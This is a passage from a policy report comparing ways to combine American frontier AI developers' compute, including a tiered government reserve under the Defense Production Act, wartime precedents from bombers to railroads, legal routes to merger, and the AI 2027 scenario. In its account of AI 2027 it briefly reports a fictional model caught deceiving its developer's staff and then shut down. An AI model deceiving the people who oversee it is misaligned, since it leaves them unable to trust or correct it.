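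The amendment would be much quicker to use than section 708. Companies would need no government sponsor, public meeting or approval, and would have to give notice only for a coordinated delay or limit. They would still have to prove their good faith in court, and companies exchanging assistance could not fix prices, share price information or divide markets. The lighter procedure would also make abuse easier. Two leading developers could call a delay a safety measure when its main effect was to hold back a smaller rival that had joined them. The attorney general could ask a court to stop them, but would have to discover the real purpose first.

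| Measure | Antitrust protection | Coverage of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay | None | Its three steps do not include sharing compute |
| White House accord | None | None |
| Super Intelligence Force | None from its creation alone | None from its creation alone |
| Schiff–Banks amendment | Yes, if Congress enacts it | Hardware, for AI security work only |
| Section 708 | Yes, already law | Whatever an approved agreement covers |

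The amendment would offer protection only if it were included in the final law, so section 708 is currently the more useful tool for pooling compute.

### A reserve agreed in advance

The following illustration, which is not an official proposal, combines a section 708 agreement with contracts like those for the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. Each company would sign its own contract with the Commerce Department covering quantity, notice and price. The three companies would use the agreement only for what they had to settle together, such as network links, scheduling and security.

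Suppose A, B and C still own 2.0, 1.2 and 0.8 million H100-equivalents, and each commits the same share. Each tier includes the machines in the one before it.

| Tier | Share | Total H100-equivalents | Notice | Longest use | Price per accelerator-hour | Cost of full use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 percent | 80,000 | 24 hours | 14 days | $5 | $134 million |
| 2 | 10 percent | 400,000 | 7 days | 60 days | $4 | $2.3 billion |
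| 3 | 30 percent | 1.2 million | 30 days | 90 days | $3 | $7.8 billion |

The commerce secretary could activate the first tier for a cyberattack. The second might need the approval of two cabinet members, and the third might need the president's. Prices would fall with longer notice because a company could move its customers in a more orderly way. The government would settle prices with each company separately so that the three companies never had to discuss them with each other.

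Companies could keep the first tier in use by renting it to customers who accept that they may lose it at short notice. Amazon already sells capacity on such terms, with a two-minute warning. If the government paid five cents an hour per accelerator for the right to call on 80,000 of them, the fee would be $35 million a year. Renting the same accelerators at $2 an hour each and leaving them idle would cost $1.4 billion a year.

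Twice a year, each company would lend 1,000 accelerators for a two-day drill. At the first-tier price, each drill would cost $720,000. Officials would give the companies a real job, such as searching old government software for weaknesses, and measure how long they took to start and how much computing power they lost in combining the machines. Officials should run some drills without warning, because a company with a month to prepare will respond faster than it could in an emergency.

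A company could leave the pool with six months' notice, but not during an activation. These limits would have to be in its separate contract, because FEMA's rules let a participant quit a voluntary agreement by written notice, and any contrary term in the agreement is void. If B quit the agreement during an emergency, it would still owe the government its machines, but it would have no antitrust defense for any further joint work with A and C.

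Equal shares are fair to the companies but would make the reserve a poor choice for one large training run. At 70 percent efficiency, the third tier would deliver the equivalent of 840,000 H100s, less than the million A could release alone. A separate, larger contract with A would suit such a run better.

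## What earlier wartime pools and takeovers achieved

Governments have combined the resources of rival companies before, though never their AI compute. Five American cases from the two world wars and a British one from the Cold War range from a loose pool to outright mergers. Several are highly regarded. But in nearly every case the government also spent heavily, promised to buy the output or paid for new plants, so production figures alone cannot show how much the pooling contributed.

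### Three companies and one bomber

On May 4, 1941, seven months before the United States entered World War II, President Roosevelt ordered heavy bomber production raised to 500 a month, according to *Production Planning and Organization*, a chapter of the Army Air Forces' official history. Boeing could not build enough of its four-engine B-17s to meet its share, so the Air Corps and the Office of Production Management, a civilian agency, organized a pool in which Douglas and Vega, a Lockheed subsidiary, would build the B-17 under license from Boeing. The Auckland Star's *Pooling Scheme* (1941) reported that the three companies had acted at the War Department's request and that each would build complete bombers with interchangeable parts.

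A joint committee of the three companies coordinated the work. RR Auction, which listed a 1942 Douglas assembly diagram, says the committee provided sample aircraft and blueprints. Douglas also sent engineers to Seattle to study the bomber at Boeing's plant. According to a press caption in the Detroit Public Library, Boeing was meanwhile building Douglas attack bombers for Britain, so the companies were learning from each other.

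Each company kept its owners, managers and other products, and Douglas sold its B-17s to the Army under its own contract. Douglas delivered 3,000, according to Aero Vintage Books, and Vega delivered 2,750. Boeing built almost 7,000, so its two partners produced about 45 percent of the total. From the summer of 1943, Douglas and Vega each delivered about 100 a month, while Boeing peaked at 362 in March 1944.

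The pool was easy to end because the companies had never merged anything. Boeing stopped building B-17s in April 1945, and the other two companies finished that summer. The Army still had 1,925 on order from Douglas when the war ended.

### How much of that was pooling?

*Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of the official history, calls the three companies "one of the most effective production teams of the war". But it attributes the wider aircraft program's success largely to early action and the factories that resulted. The government paid 89 percent of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945. Douglas built its B-17s in a new plant at Long Beach, and Vega greatly expanded its plant at Burbank.

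The next chapter, *The Production Record*, credits new production techniques more than any other factor. At Boeing's Seattle plant, the labor needed to build one B-17 fell from 35,400 hours in January 1943 to 18,600 a year later. That improvement alone would have almost doubled output with the same workforce, and Boeing achieved it in its own plant. The two chapters differ on whether factories or techniques mattered most, but neither ranks pooling first.

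Managers may have been the most valuable thing Douglas and Vega brought to the pool. The five leading airframe companies employed an average of 3,500 people each in 1938 and more than 100,000 by the end of 1943. A study quoted in the official history found that the time needed to build up management was among the main limits on the expansion. The government could have given Boeing the Long Beach plant, but Boeing would then have had to find people to run it, while Douglas already had managers who knew how to build airplanes.

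The companies also divided the work simply. In *Second Source Manufacturing*, Johnstone (2023) distinguishes second-source production, in which another company makes the same product, from work-sharing, in which each company makes a different part. The B-17 pool was mainly second-source production, so if Vega fell behind, Boeing could still deliver complete bombers.

A similar pool for another bomber, the B-24, began with more work-sharing. Ford would make sets of parts at Willow Run in Michigan. Consolidated, the aircraft's designer, and Douglas would assemble them in Texas and Oklahoma. The government later had Ford build complete bombers too. Ford took longer than most manufacturers to get into production and needed more help than it had expected, although by 1944 Willow Run produced more airframe weight than any other American plant. Ford's inexperience with aircraft contributed to the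 delay, and work-sharing may have too, but nobody can say how much each mattered.

### Two years to full production

The two new producers in the B-17 pool each reached a steady 100 aircraft a month about two years after the agreement. Across the program as a whole, a new assembly plant took 18 months on average to produce its first acceptable aircraft and 31 months to reach full operation. None of the new combat-aircraft plants that the government had authorized since June 1940 had produced a plane when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. A 90-day AI pool would end long before a comparable factory could start production.

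Even this schedule depended on having a design ready. All the aircraft the Army Air Forces fought with were in production or development before Pearl Harbor, according to *AAF Aircraft of World War II*. Turning a new idea into a weapon in use rarely took less than three years and often took more than five.

The manufacturers wanted the government to freeze its designs so that they could make thousands of identical aircraft. The Air Corps could not freeze them because combat kept revealing new needs, such as more armor or fuel. As a compromise, it let the factories build a standard model and send the finished aircraft to modification centers, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. Even the B-17's parts were not perfectly interchangeable. Factories shipped some pieces without drilled holes so that mechanics could fit them by hand, according to General Aviation News' *Production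 miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020).

### Why companies held back

Aircraft companies resisted bringing in carmakers for fear of creating new competitors. The carmakers were enjoying their best sales in years and did not much want the work either. By early 1941, officials had concluded that no carmaker would convert its existing plants unless its rivals did the same, because a company that converted alone would lose its place in the market. They gave the carmakers new plants instead.

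In December 1940, the union leader Walter Reuther proposed pooling the car industry's machine tools to build 500 fighters a day. The companies replied that they could convert only 10 to 15 percent of their tools to military work. By June 1942, after the government had stopped passenger car production, they had converted 66 percent.

The car companies had badly underestimated how much they could convert, whether or not they did so honestly. Officials asking AI companies how much compute they can release should expect similarly low answers. The car companies' error does not prove that Reuther was right, because he wanted fighters when the Air Corps needed bombers and assumed that car production could continue.

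A dispute over profits also delayed aircraft contracts. In June 1940 Congress lowered the limit on aircraft makers' profits from 12 to 8 percent of cost, and the manufacturers refused to sign. Seven weeks after Congress had provided money for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for 33. The public suspected the companies of putting profit before patriotism, but military officials had considerable sympathy for them. The impasse ended that autumn, when Congress replaced the limit with a tax on excess profits and let companies write off new plants over five years.

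### Rubber: a shared recipe and 51 plants

More than 95 percent of the world's natural rubber came from areas within Japan's reach, according to American Affairs. In December 1941, Standard Oil of New Jersey and the four largest tire companies (Goodyear, Goodrich, Firestone and U.S. Rubber) agreed to share their patents and technical information on synthetic rubber. The agreement gave the information to the Rubber Reserve Company, a government corporation. The Polymer Science Learning Center describes it as the first time so many American companies had agreed to share trade secrets.

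In March 1942, industry and government agreed on one recipe for the main product, GR-S, which resembled a rubber that German chemists had developed before the war. The companies designed and ran the plants, but the government owned them, controlled the raw materials and took the output. This removed most of the companies' risk, because they received fees for operating the plants and did not have to worry that cheap natural rubber would ruin their investment after the war.

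The United States created a large synthetic rubber industry in about three years. American companies had produced only 3,271 long tons of GR-S, a synthetic rubber, by mid-1942, but they produced 756,000 in 1945, according to ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008). The program had about 51 plants. Estimates of all synthetic rubber produced in 1945 differ. ICIS gives just over 830,000 tonnes, while American Affairs gives more than a million tons.

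American Affairs regards the synthetic rubber program as one of the most successful industrial policies in the country's history, but the economic historian Alexander Field, quoted in Conversable Economist's *When Rubber Was the Critical Imported Good* (2026), complains that writers have "uncritically lionized" it. The new plants did not end the shortage, because manufacturers had to blend synthetic rubber with natural rubber in almost all products and could not use it at all in some. The plants were also late, with Field dating the first finished plant for butadiene, the main ingredient, to April 1943. One of the largest plants, at Institute in West Virginia, shipped its first rubber on March 31 that year, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia.

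Field's objection does not contradict the production figures, but it weakens the claim that the program solved the problem. For most of the first year and a half after Pearl Harbor, the country had to rely on stockpiles, rationing and recycled rubber.

Shared knowledge alone produced very little rubber. The companies agreed to share patents in December 1941, but output remained tiny until the new plants opened more than a year later. Sharing was probably still useful, because the companies could build many plants at once from one recipe without first fighting over patents. Cost did not hold them back because the government was paying. GR-S sold for 36 cents a pound during the war, while natural rubber had averaged nearer 10 cents in peacetime, according to Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph*.

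The government took about ten years to leave the rubber business. It shut the plant at Institute in 1946 and later sold the butadiene units to Union Carbide, but it kept much of the industry through the Korean War and sold most of the remaining plants in 1955. The agreement also did not prevent every dispute over inventions. In an interview published by the Science History Institute, a former head of the government's rubber research recalled patent actions involving General Tire, which had not been one of the original five companies.

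### Penicillin: selecting the companies that could help

In the summer of 1941, two Oxford scientists brought penicillin to the United States because British companies, which were being bombed and lacked equipment, could not produce enough. An Agriculture Department laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, found better ways to grow the mold. The American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* names five companies that took part in production research: Abbott, Lederle, Merck, Pfizer and Squibb. They kept their own laboratories and methods but reported progress to a government committee, which could pass on results with their consent. Merck and Squibb also agreed to share results with each other in 1942, and Pfizer joined them.

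The War Production Board took charge of expanding penicillin production in 1943. It considered 175 producers and chose only about 20, according to Medicines Law & Policy's *Ensuring IP rights aren't a barrier to scaling up* (2021). The Board looked for companies with experience in penicillin or fermentation, trained staff and suitable buildings. The chosen companies received top priority for construction materials, as NDHI's *Medical Innovation* explains, and the Army helped them get equipment.

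The companies paid for most of the new plants, with help from tax relief, and the government built several others. The armed forces were an almost certain buyer. A year before the invasion of Normandy in June 1944, the Board was already planning to supply penicillin to all Allied troops, according to the National WWII Museum's *Medical Innovations*. American output is usually given as 21 billion units in 1943 and 6.8 trillion in 1945, a more than 300-fold increase. In March 1945 the Board let pharmacies sell penicillin as normal, and the companies went back to competing.

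Some historians credit the success of wartime penicillin production to government leadership and the open exchange of results. Others emphasize the companies' existing expertise. Pfizer, for example, had made citric acid by fermentation long before the war, and adapted its deep tanks to penicillin. Both accounts fit the Board's choice of companies. It selected only some manufacturers because an inexperienced producer would have used up scarce equipment and delivered little. A similar argument supports leaving Company C out of a joint training run.

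A second penicillin project, run at the same time, tried to synthesize the drug without the mold. Perhaps a thousand American and British chemists worked on it and shared their findings through their governments. They learned a lot about the molecule but found no practical process before the war ended, and a chemist at MIT did not achieve a full synthesis until 1957. The combined companies greatly improved a process that already worked, but the larger research pool could not produce a discovery on schedule.

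### The railroads under one manager

The United States entered World War I with too few freight cars in the right places. By the end of 1916, the shortage exceeded 114,000 cars, according to Michael Martorelli's history of the takeover in *Financial History* (2024). In April 1917, the railroads formed a committee to coordinate their traffic voluntarily. The committee made real improvements, but EBSCO's *The Use of US Railroads During Wartime* reports that President Wilson thought the government had to make some decisions itself.

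The committee had two problems that an AI pool would also face. A railroad that sent freight over a rival's emptier line lost the income, and the law forbade railroads to pool their earnings to make up for it. Government agencies also gave priority to so much freight that the designation became meaningless. Priority freight reportedly made up 85 percent of the traffic on one busy division of the Pennsylvania Railroad.

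Wilson took control of the railroads on December 28, 1917, under a power Congress had given him the year before. Truman had no such authority when he seized the steel mills in 1952. Wilson's treasury secretary, William McAdoo, became director general of the new US Railroad Administration. He hired experienced railroad executives to run the system and told them to put aside loyalty to their own companies. The companies kept their legal existence and their property. Burns writes in *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)* that the government in effect rented the lines.

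In March 1918, the U.S. Congress authorized Wilson to guarantee each railroad a yearly payment equal to its average net operating income over the three years to June 30, 1917. Congress also promised to keep the lines in good repair, suspended the antitrust and anti-pooling laws, and let the agency change rates without long hearings.

McAdoo's agency could now send freight by the best route, whichever railroad owned the tracks. It combined ticket offices and terminals, cut duplicate passenger trains, and held back some freight until a ship or warehouse had room for it. It also ordered about 100,000 freight cars and more than 1,800 locomotives to standard designs that different railroads could use. The worst congestion cleared during 1918, though better weather also helped after a very hard winter.

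Later government accounts put the government's total loss over the 26 months at roughly $1.1 billion. It had promised the companies a fixed income, so it bore the loss whenever costs rose faster than revenue. In 1918 McAdoo raised wages substantially but raised rates too little to cover costs, and in 1919 costs kept rising while rates stayed the same.

Defenders of the agency reply that its job was to move troops and supplies, not to make a profit, and that private railroads would have faced much the same inflation. Martorelli (2024) calls the experiment "reasonably successful, but nonetheless controversial". The historian Albro Martin argued that federal regulators had caused the crisis by refusing the railroads adequate rate increases for years, which left them short of investment. Some of Martorelli's figures are consistent with this, since freight traffic grew by 32 percent in 1916 but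 revenue by only 17 percent. If Martin is right, the takeover made up for an earlier policy failure, and its results are a poor guide to how central control would affect a healthy industry.

### Giving the railroads back

Soon after the war, McAdoo surprised many people by proposing to extend federal control of the railroads by five years, according to Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways*. He thought private owners would not make the investment the lines needed. Congress refused, and the government returned the railroads on March 1, 1920. It guaranteed their income for another six months, and *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads* puts the additional federal money at more than $530 million.

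Some owners thought they got back less than they had handed over. *USRA and Utah Railroads* recounts that the Western Pacific claimed $14.3 million in damages within six weeks. It complained, among other things, that a rival's heavy traffic had run over its light rails during federal control and damaged the track. The National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records* shows that work on the final accounts continued after the handover and that the government did not abolish the agency until 1939.

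The law of March 1918 set both the return date and the payment formula, but a campaign to keep government control and a long dispute over damage still followed. A government that took over AI data centers could limit such a dispute by recording the machines' condition and which customers were using them on the first day. Accelerators also lose value much faster than railroad track, so if a claim took years to settle, the machines might be obsolete by then.

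### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a single government project that relied on private contractors. The Army took charge in the summer of 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in command that September. He chose the main contractors and set their goals. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide each ran a plant that separated the kind of uranium needed for a bomb. The University of California managed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

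The companies stayed separate and kept their other business. The government reimbursed their costs, usually added a fixed fee, and owned the plants. DuPont accepted a fee of one dollar and gave up its claim to patents from the work, partly because the public had accused it of profiteering after World War I.

Groves also secured the highest priority rating, AAA, for his project. Its initial rating was too low to get scarce materials quickly, and the head of the War Production Board raised it after Groves threatened to take the matter to the president. When copper ran short, the project borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury for its electromagnets. It returned nearly all the silver, the last of it in 1970.

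The Manhattan Project tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, about three years after the Army took over. By the end of that year, the project had cost about $1.9 billion. More than 80 percent of that went to the industrial plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and only about 4 percent went to Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb.

This makes it hard to credit the result to bringing everyone under one command. Scientists had discovered fission in 1938, and British physicists had argued in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Groves also had enough money to pursue several ways of producing bomb material at once, when nobody knew which would work. He later ran partly enriched uranium from one plant through the next. A smaller project, even a well-organized one, might have chosen the wrong method.

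Participants disagreed about how well the organization worked. To protect secrets, Groves let most people know only what their own jobs required. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade Roosevelt to take up atomic research, complained that this had seriously delayed the work because scientists could not learn from each other. Groves thought it kept them focused and limited what a spy could learn. Both arguments had some merit, but the secrecy did not stop Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, from passing the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.

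The Manhattan Project's plants and laboratories stayed in government hands after the war. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took them over at the start of 1947, and Los Alamos and Oak Ridge still do government research today. Congress had good reasons not to hand bomb factories to private owners. A national AI project might produce a system that officials thought equally dangerous, in which case the project would be just as hard to dissolve.

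### British aircraft companies merge

By the late 1950s, about 15 British aircraft companies were still in business, according to Grace's Guide's *Hawker Siddeley Aviation*, and the government thought there was too little work for them. On September 16, 1957, officials called the companies' leaders to a meeting in London and told them that the contract for a new bomber would go only to a group of companies working together, according to *British Aircraft Corporation*.

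The government used its position as the main customer to encourage companies to merge, without ordering them to. It offered a bomber contract, continued research money and help with promising new airliners, according to the Science Museum Group's *British Aircraft Corporation*. In January 1959, Vickers-Armstrongs won the contract for the bomber, the TSR-2, with English Electric as subcontractor.

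In 1960, Vickers, English Electric and Bristol merged their aircraft businesses into the British Aircraft Corporation (BAC), which also took in Hunting. Vickers and English Electric each received 40 percent of BAC's shares in return for their aircraft factories, and Bristol received 20 percent. All three kept their other businesses. Most of the remaining large aircraft companies joined Hawker Siddeley.

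*BAC TSR-2*, a history by BAC's successor, BAE Systems, describes "huge government pressure" on aircraft companies to merge. The pressure changed who owned the industry, but the merged companies took longer to become single organizations. Hawker Siddeley, for example, kept the old company names until 1963.

The policy's first major project, the TSR-2 aircraft, failed. It flew in September 1964, but a new government canceled the program in April 1965 as costs soared. In *Why the cancellation of the TSR-2 may have been a good thing*, Smith (2019), an engineer who worked on later British military aircraft, is less critical of the decision than the many British enthusiasts who still regard it as a disaster. He thinks the airframe had great potential but blames an overambitious requirement for range at low level and supersonic speed. The engine, electronics and sensors all needed development at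 the same time. He also agrees that the industry needed rationalizing.

If Smith is right, the merger was not the main cause of the failure. Combining two design teams while designing a very difficult aircraft can hardly have helped Vickers and English Electric, but a single company with the same requirements might have failed too.

According to Skinner's *British Aircraft Corporation*, BAC later built or helped build Concorde and the Jaguar and Tornado warplanes. Its record is therefore mixed, and nobody knows what the separate companies would have built. The merger was also the hardest of the six arrangements to undo. The three parent companies never took their factories back, and in 1977 the government nationalized BAC and Hawker Siddeley and merged them with Scottish Aviation to form British Aerospace.

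### Comparing the six cases with AI

The main lesson of the rubber and bomber programs is that new plants take one to three years. This does not apply directly to AI companies, which would be pooling equipment that already exists. It matters more whether the participants have a common design, whether their equipment is interchangeable, and how easily one participant can copy what another knows. The last two rows of the table describe the two main uses of an AI pool.

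| Case | Common design | Interchangeable equipment | Copying knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-17 | An existing aircraft | Most parts, with some hand-fitting | Needed drawings, sample aircraft and visiting engineers |
| Rubber | One recipe from 1942 | Many plants made the same product | Needed shared patents and operating experience |
| Penicillin | The same drug, made by different methods | Limited | Mold samples were easy to copy, factory skills were not |
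| Railroads | Shared track width and operating practice | Freight cars could run on most lines | Little needed |
| Manhattan Project | None at first | Little, because each method had its own plant | Deliberately restricted |
| TSR-2 | A new aircraft | Little | Two design teams had to learn to work together |
| Running an existing AI model | The finished model | Good, once the software works on each type of chip | Easy, because weights are a computer file |
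| Training a new AI model | Partly known methods, uncertain result | Poor across different chips and slow networks | Documents and code help, but much depends on staff |

Running many copies of an existing model most resembles the B-17 pool, because each cloud provider would produce the same thing independently and a failure at one would not stop the others. In some ways it would be easier. Douglas needed a new factory, thousands of trained workers and about two years to build bombers, while a cloud provider with compatible chips could receive a model in hours and perhaps offer a working service within days. The computing consortium of 2020 also began work within days, but its task was even easier because it ran separate research projects.

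A joint training run is closer to TSR-2, with several organizations working on one product that does not exist yet. The penicillin chemists are another warning, because they failed to synthesize the drug despite having plenty of people and sharing their results freely. The Manhattan Project is the strongest counterexample, since it produced something new on a tight schedule, but it had an enormous budget, three years and several methods running in parallel. A 90-day pool would have none of these except perhaps the budget.

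The railroad takeover is a relevant precedent for using idle computing capacity. American railroads had adopted nearly the same track width decades earlier, so one company's freight cars could run on another's track. The Railroad Administration therefore gained usable capacity simply by ignoring which company owned the tracks. A scheduler that controlled Nvidia machines at three companies could use their spare capacity much as McAdoo's managers used empty tracks, but no comparable standard covers different types of accelerators.

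Knowledge that is easy to copy speeds up a pool but puts the participants at greater risk. When Boeing gave Douglas the drawings for the B-17, Boeing still had the larger B-29, and the government was the only important customer for either bomber. A frontier developer that gives its newest model to a competitor gives away most of what it currently sells, and the competitor can use the model to improve its own. The US government returned the silver to the Treasury and the lines to the railroads, but it could not recover the bomb design that Fuchs had given away.

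## Choosing between pooling compute and merging companies

Officials cannot take back knowledge that companies have shared, so they have to decide before the work begins how closely to combine the companies. Most proposals use one of four arrangements.

The four options are a shared pool, a transfer of compute to the leading developer, a full merger and a joint project. In a joint project, companies lend machines and people to one team for a fixed period. That team trains one model while the companies continue the rest of their business.

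| | Shared pool | Joint project | Transfer to the leader | Full merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days for running models, longer for training | Weeks to months | Weeks, if rivals consent and the chips match | Months to years |
| Usable compute | What each company can spare | The same, with better scheduling | Most of the rivals' machines | The most, eventually |
| Duplicated work | Mostly continues | Falls inside the project | Ends at the rivals | Falls furthest |
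| Diversity of research | High | Medium | Low | Low, unless managers protect it |
| Safety effort | Independent teams can check each other | Experts study one model together | The leader gains time, if it uses it | One large team, no equal outside it |
| Security | As good as the weakest member | One guarded project, several employers | Fewer owners and sites | Fewest organizations, biggest target |
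| Reversibility | Easy | Easy for machines, not for knowledge | Hard after a few months | Very hard |
| Legal feasibility | Good, with section 708 | Good by consent | Doubtful without consent | Needs consent or a new law |

These are judgments, because nobody has tried any of the four with frontier developers. A badly run pool could easily do worse than a well-run merger.

### What closer combination gains and loses

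A merger frees less compute than it seems to. Companies A, B and C reserve more than half of their machines for essential services, which customers will still need after a merger. Merging also wouldn't let TPUs run software written for Nvidia chips.

Ending duplicated work may matter more. Suppose experiments take up half of the 1.72 million H100-equivalents that the three companies can release, and a third of those experiments repeat something a rival has already tried. Ending the repetition would free about 290,000 H100-equivalents, more than the 240,000 that C contributes to the pool. A merger or a joint project could capture most of that gain. Companies in a shared pool could capture some of it by exchanging lists of failed experiments, although such lists are valuable secrets.

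Merging companies means that fewer people try different things. If three teams each have an independent 30 percent chance of solving a hard technical problem, at least one will succeed 66 percent of the time. A merged team would have to more than double the 30 percent chance of a single team to do as well. The advantage of separate teams is smaller in practice, because researchers at rival companies read the same papers, change jobs and often make the same mistakes. A merged project can also run several methods in parallel, as General Groves did to produce material for the atomic bomb. But a single manager could quickly cancel some of those methods, which no manager could do across separate companies.

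Safety work involves a similar trade-off. In a merged company, one large team could study the most capable model with full access to its weights and training records. But if that team missed a problem, no other organization would have the same machines and expertise to find it. A joint project with borrowed staff is a reasonable compromise, because the researchers can describe their concerns when they return to their own companies, provided their secrecy agreements allow it.

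Every arrangement becomes harder to undo over time, especially the transfer. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so they would have more than doubled in size by the time a developer got its machines back after six months. The developer's best researchers would probably have left for the company that had the compute.

### Legal routes to a merger

The simplest way to merge the companies is with their consent. Alphabet's board could probably decide to contribute Google DeepMind, which is a subsidiary. Merging OpenAI would need the cooperation of the nonprofit foundation that controls it, and merging Anthropic would involve the trust that can choose most of its directors. Shareholders would normally vote too.

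Companies that agree to merge must still comply with antitrust law. The Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and a merger of leading AI developers would be an obvious target for a lawsuit. Companies must report large deals to the FTC and the Justice Department and usually wait 30 days before closing. An administration that wanted the merger could shorten the wait and decline to sue, but states and private parties can sue on their own, and a later administration could still challenge the merger. In 1949 the government sued over General Motors shares that DuPont had bought some 30 years earlier, and in 1957 the Supreme Court ruled for the government.

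Section 708 would not solve this problem, because agreements under it expire after five years unless officials renew them, while a merger has no expiry date.

A government can also use its contracts to push companies to merge, as Britain did with the TSR-2. The United States applied similar pressure in 1993, when Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told defense executives at a dinner that shrinking budgets could not support them all. By the Pentagon's count, the number of main aerospace and defense contractors later fell from 51 to five. The consolidation took years, and in 1998 the Justice Department sued to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman. The government's pressure worked because the companies had few other customers. An AI developer that earns most of its money from businesses and consumers could turn the contract down.

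Congress could also merge the companies by law. In 1973 it created Conrail, which in 1976 took over the lines of Penn Central and several other bankrupt railroads in the Northeast. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1974, partly because owners who received too little could sue for the difference. The government sold Conrail to the public in 1987. Conrail is the best American precedent for a merger by statute, but the bankrupt railroads had little to bargain with. A similar law for profitable or well-funded AI companies would cost far more and meet much stronger opposition.

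### Does the Defense Production Act authorize a forced merger?

The text of the Defense Production Act does not plainly authorize the government to force companies to merge. Title I covers materials, services and facilities, but a merger also transfers shares, patents, debts and employment contracts. Title III only provides money, and section 708 applies to companies that remain separate.

Section 721 covers mergers, but it only lets the president block a foreign takeover that threatens national security or order the buyer to sell what it has bought. Congress therefore knew how to write a rule about corporate ownership, and the one it wrote separates companies. The act's declaration of policy also favors spreading industry geographically, so that one attack cannot destroy too much of it.

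The government's best answer is that it could achieve much of a merger's effect without ordering one or transferring any shares. It could allocate all of a trailing developer's machines to the leading developer, and many of the trailing developer's researchers would probably then move to where the compute was. But an order that took all of a developer's machines would be especially easy to challenge as a requisition.

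### Equity stakes

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. It paid with grants that it had promised but not yet handed over, $5.7 billion from the CHIPS Act and $3.2 billion from a program for secure military chips. The stake is passive, so the government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

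A stake like that could not force a merger. To control a developer worth $1 trillion, the government would normally need more than half of its voting shares, which would cost over $500 billion, and it would then need to do the same with a second developer. Special shares are cheaper. In 2025 the government received a "golden share" in U.S. Steel as a condition of approving its sale to Japan's Nippon Steel, which lets the government veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. But a veto would not let a president order two companies to combine.

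In 2026 senior officials reportedly discussed taking stakes in major AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested giving the government some shares voluntarily, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. If the government held shares in several developers, it would have a reason to want all of them to prosper, and perhaps some influence over them when it proposed a joint project. Both the libertarian Republican Rand Paul and the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer have objected to the administration's interventions in companies, according to an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Congress might therefore resist paying for a controlling stake.

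### The consolidation in AI 2027

The most detailed public account of an American consolidation is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues. It follows two invented companies, the American leader OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent, that both want artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

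In AI 2027, officials first mention nationalizing OpenBrain in February 2027. The president's advisers, who lead technology companies, persuade him that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". In August, the White House draws up a contingency plan to take the trailing companies' data centers under the Defense Production Act and give them to OpenBrain. That would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 percent to 50 percent, compared with 10 percent for DeepCent, its Chinese rival.

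In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the president does something close to this. OpenBrain has shut down its best model after catching it deceiving staff. The replacement is more transparent but weaker, speeding up AI research 20-fold compared with the old model's 70-fold, and DeepCent is catching up. In November the president uses the act "to effectively shut down the AGI projects" of the top five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share again rises from 20 to 50 percent. American companies hold 70 percent in total, but the remaining 20 points are in small clusters, in critical use, or too hard to bring together and secure.

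The rivals' leaders agree to all this without suing, and they accept token payments. They and much of their staff join OpenBrain under a new structure. A committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president, oversees the combined company. In the scenario's notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland write that the plan would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resisted. The scenario therefore mostly describes a voluntary merger carried out under the DPA, and it is weak support for the idea that a president could impose such a transfer on unwilling companies.

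Public estimates for the end of 2025 suggest that a real consolidation would start with less than 50 percent of the world's working supply of computing power. OpenAI used about 11 percent, and all five leading developers together used about 38 percent. To reach 50 percent, the government would have had to take nearly 2 million more H100-equivalents from cloud customers or from systems such as ad ranking.

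In the scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain increases its safety expertise fivefold by bringing in several dozen outside researchers. It does this without a merger and before it receives any rival's computing power. The transfer of computing power also frightens China, whose leaders consider going to war if they cannot get a mutual slowdown. AI 2027 presents these events as a forecast, not advice, and says it does not endorse many of the choices in either ending.

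In the scenario, Chinese companies combine in stages. They start by exchanging ideas, and later share model weights and divide the work, so that one campus trains a model, another produces data for it and a third runs experiments. The pool includes only about half of China's compute at first, because the rest runs services such as recommendation systems or is in small, scattered clusters. An American pool could grow in the same way, with a chance to stop at each stage.

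A transfer also requires one company to be clearly ahead. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), a variant of the same story, OpenBrain has two rivals only one month behind. If moving the machines took two months, the company receiving them might no longer be ahead by the end.

*AI 2027* was informed by about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, but it does not report how often the players consolidated companies. The best-known published account of such exercises, a 2024 paper on Intelligence Rising, draws on 43 games. Its main findings are about races, international agreements and cybersecurity. There seems to be no published record of how often players chose a merger or how the merged companies fared, so exercises offer no real evidence yet on the choice between pooling and merging.

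### The case for a government-led project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a single national effort in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, would decide the military balance, and that a start-up could not protect such a system from Chinese spies, nor should a company's chief executive command it. In his view, a government project would bring military-grade security and an established chain of command, and a larger American lead would allow more time for safety work.

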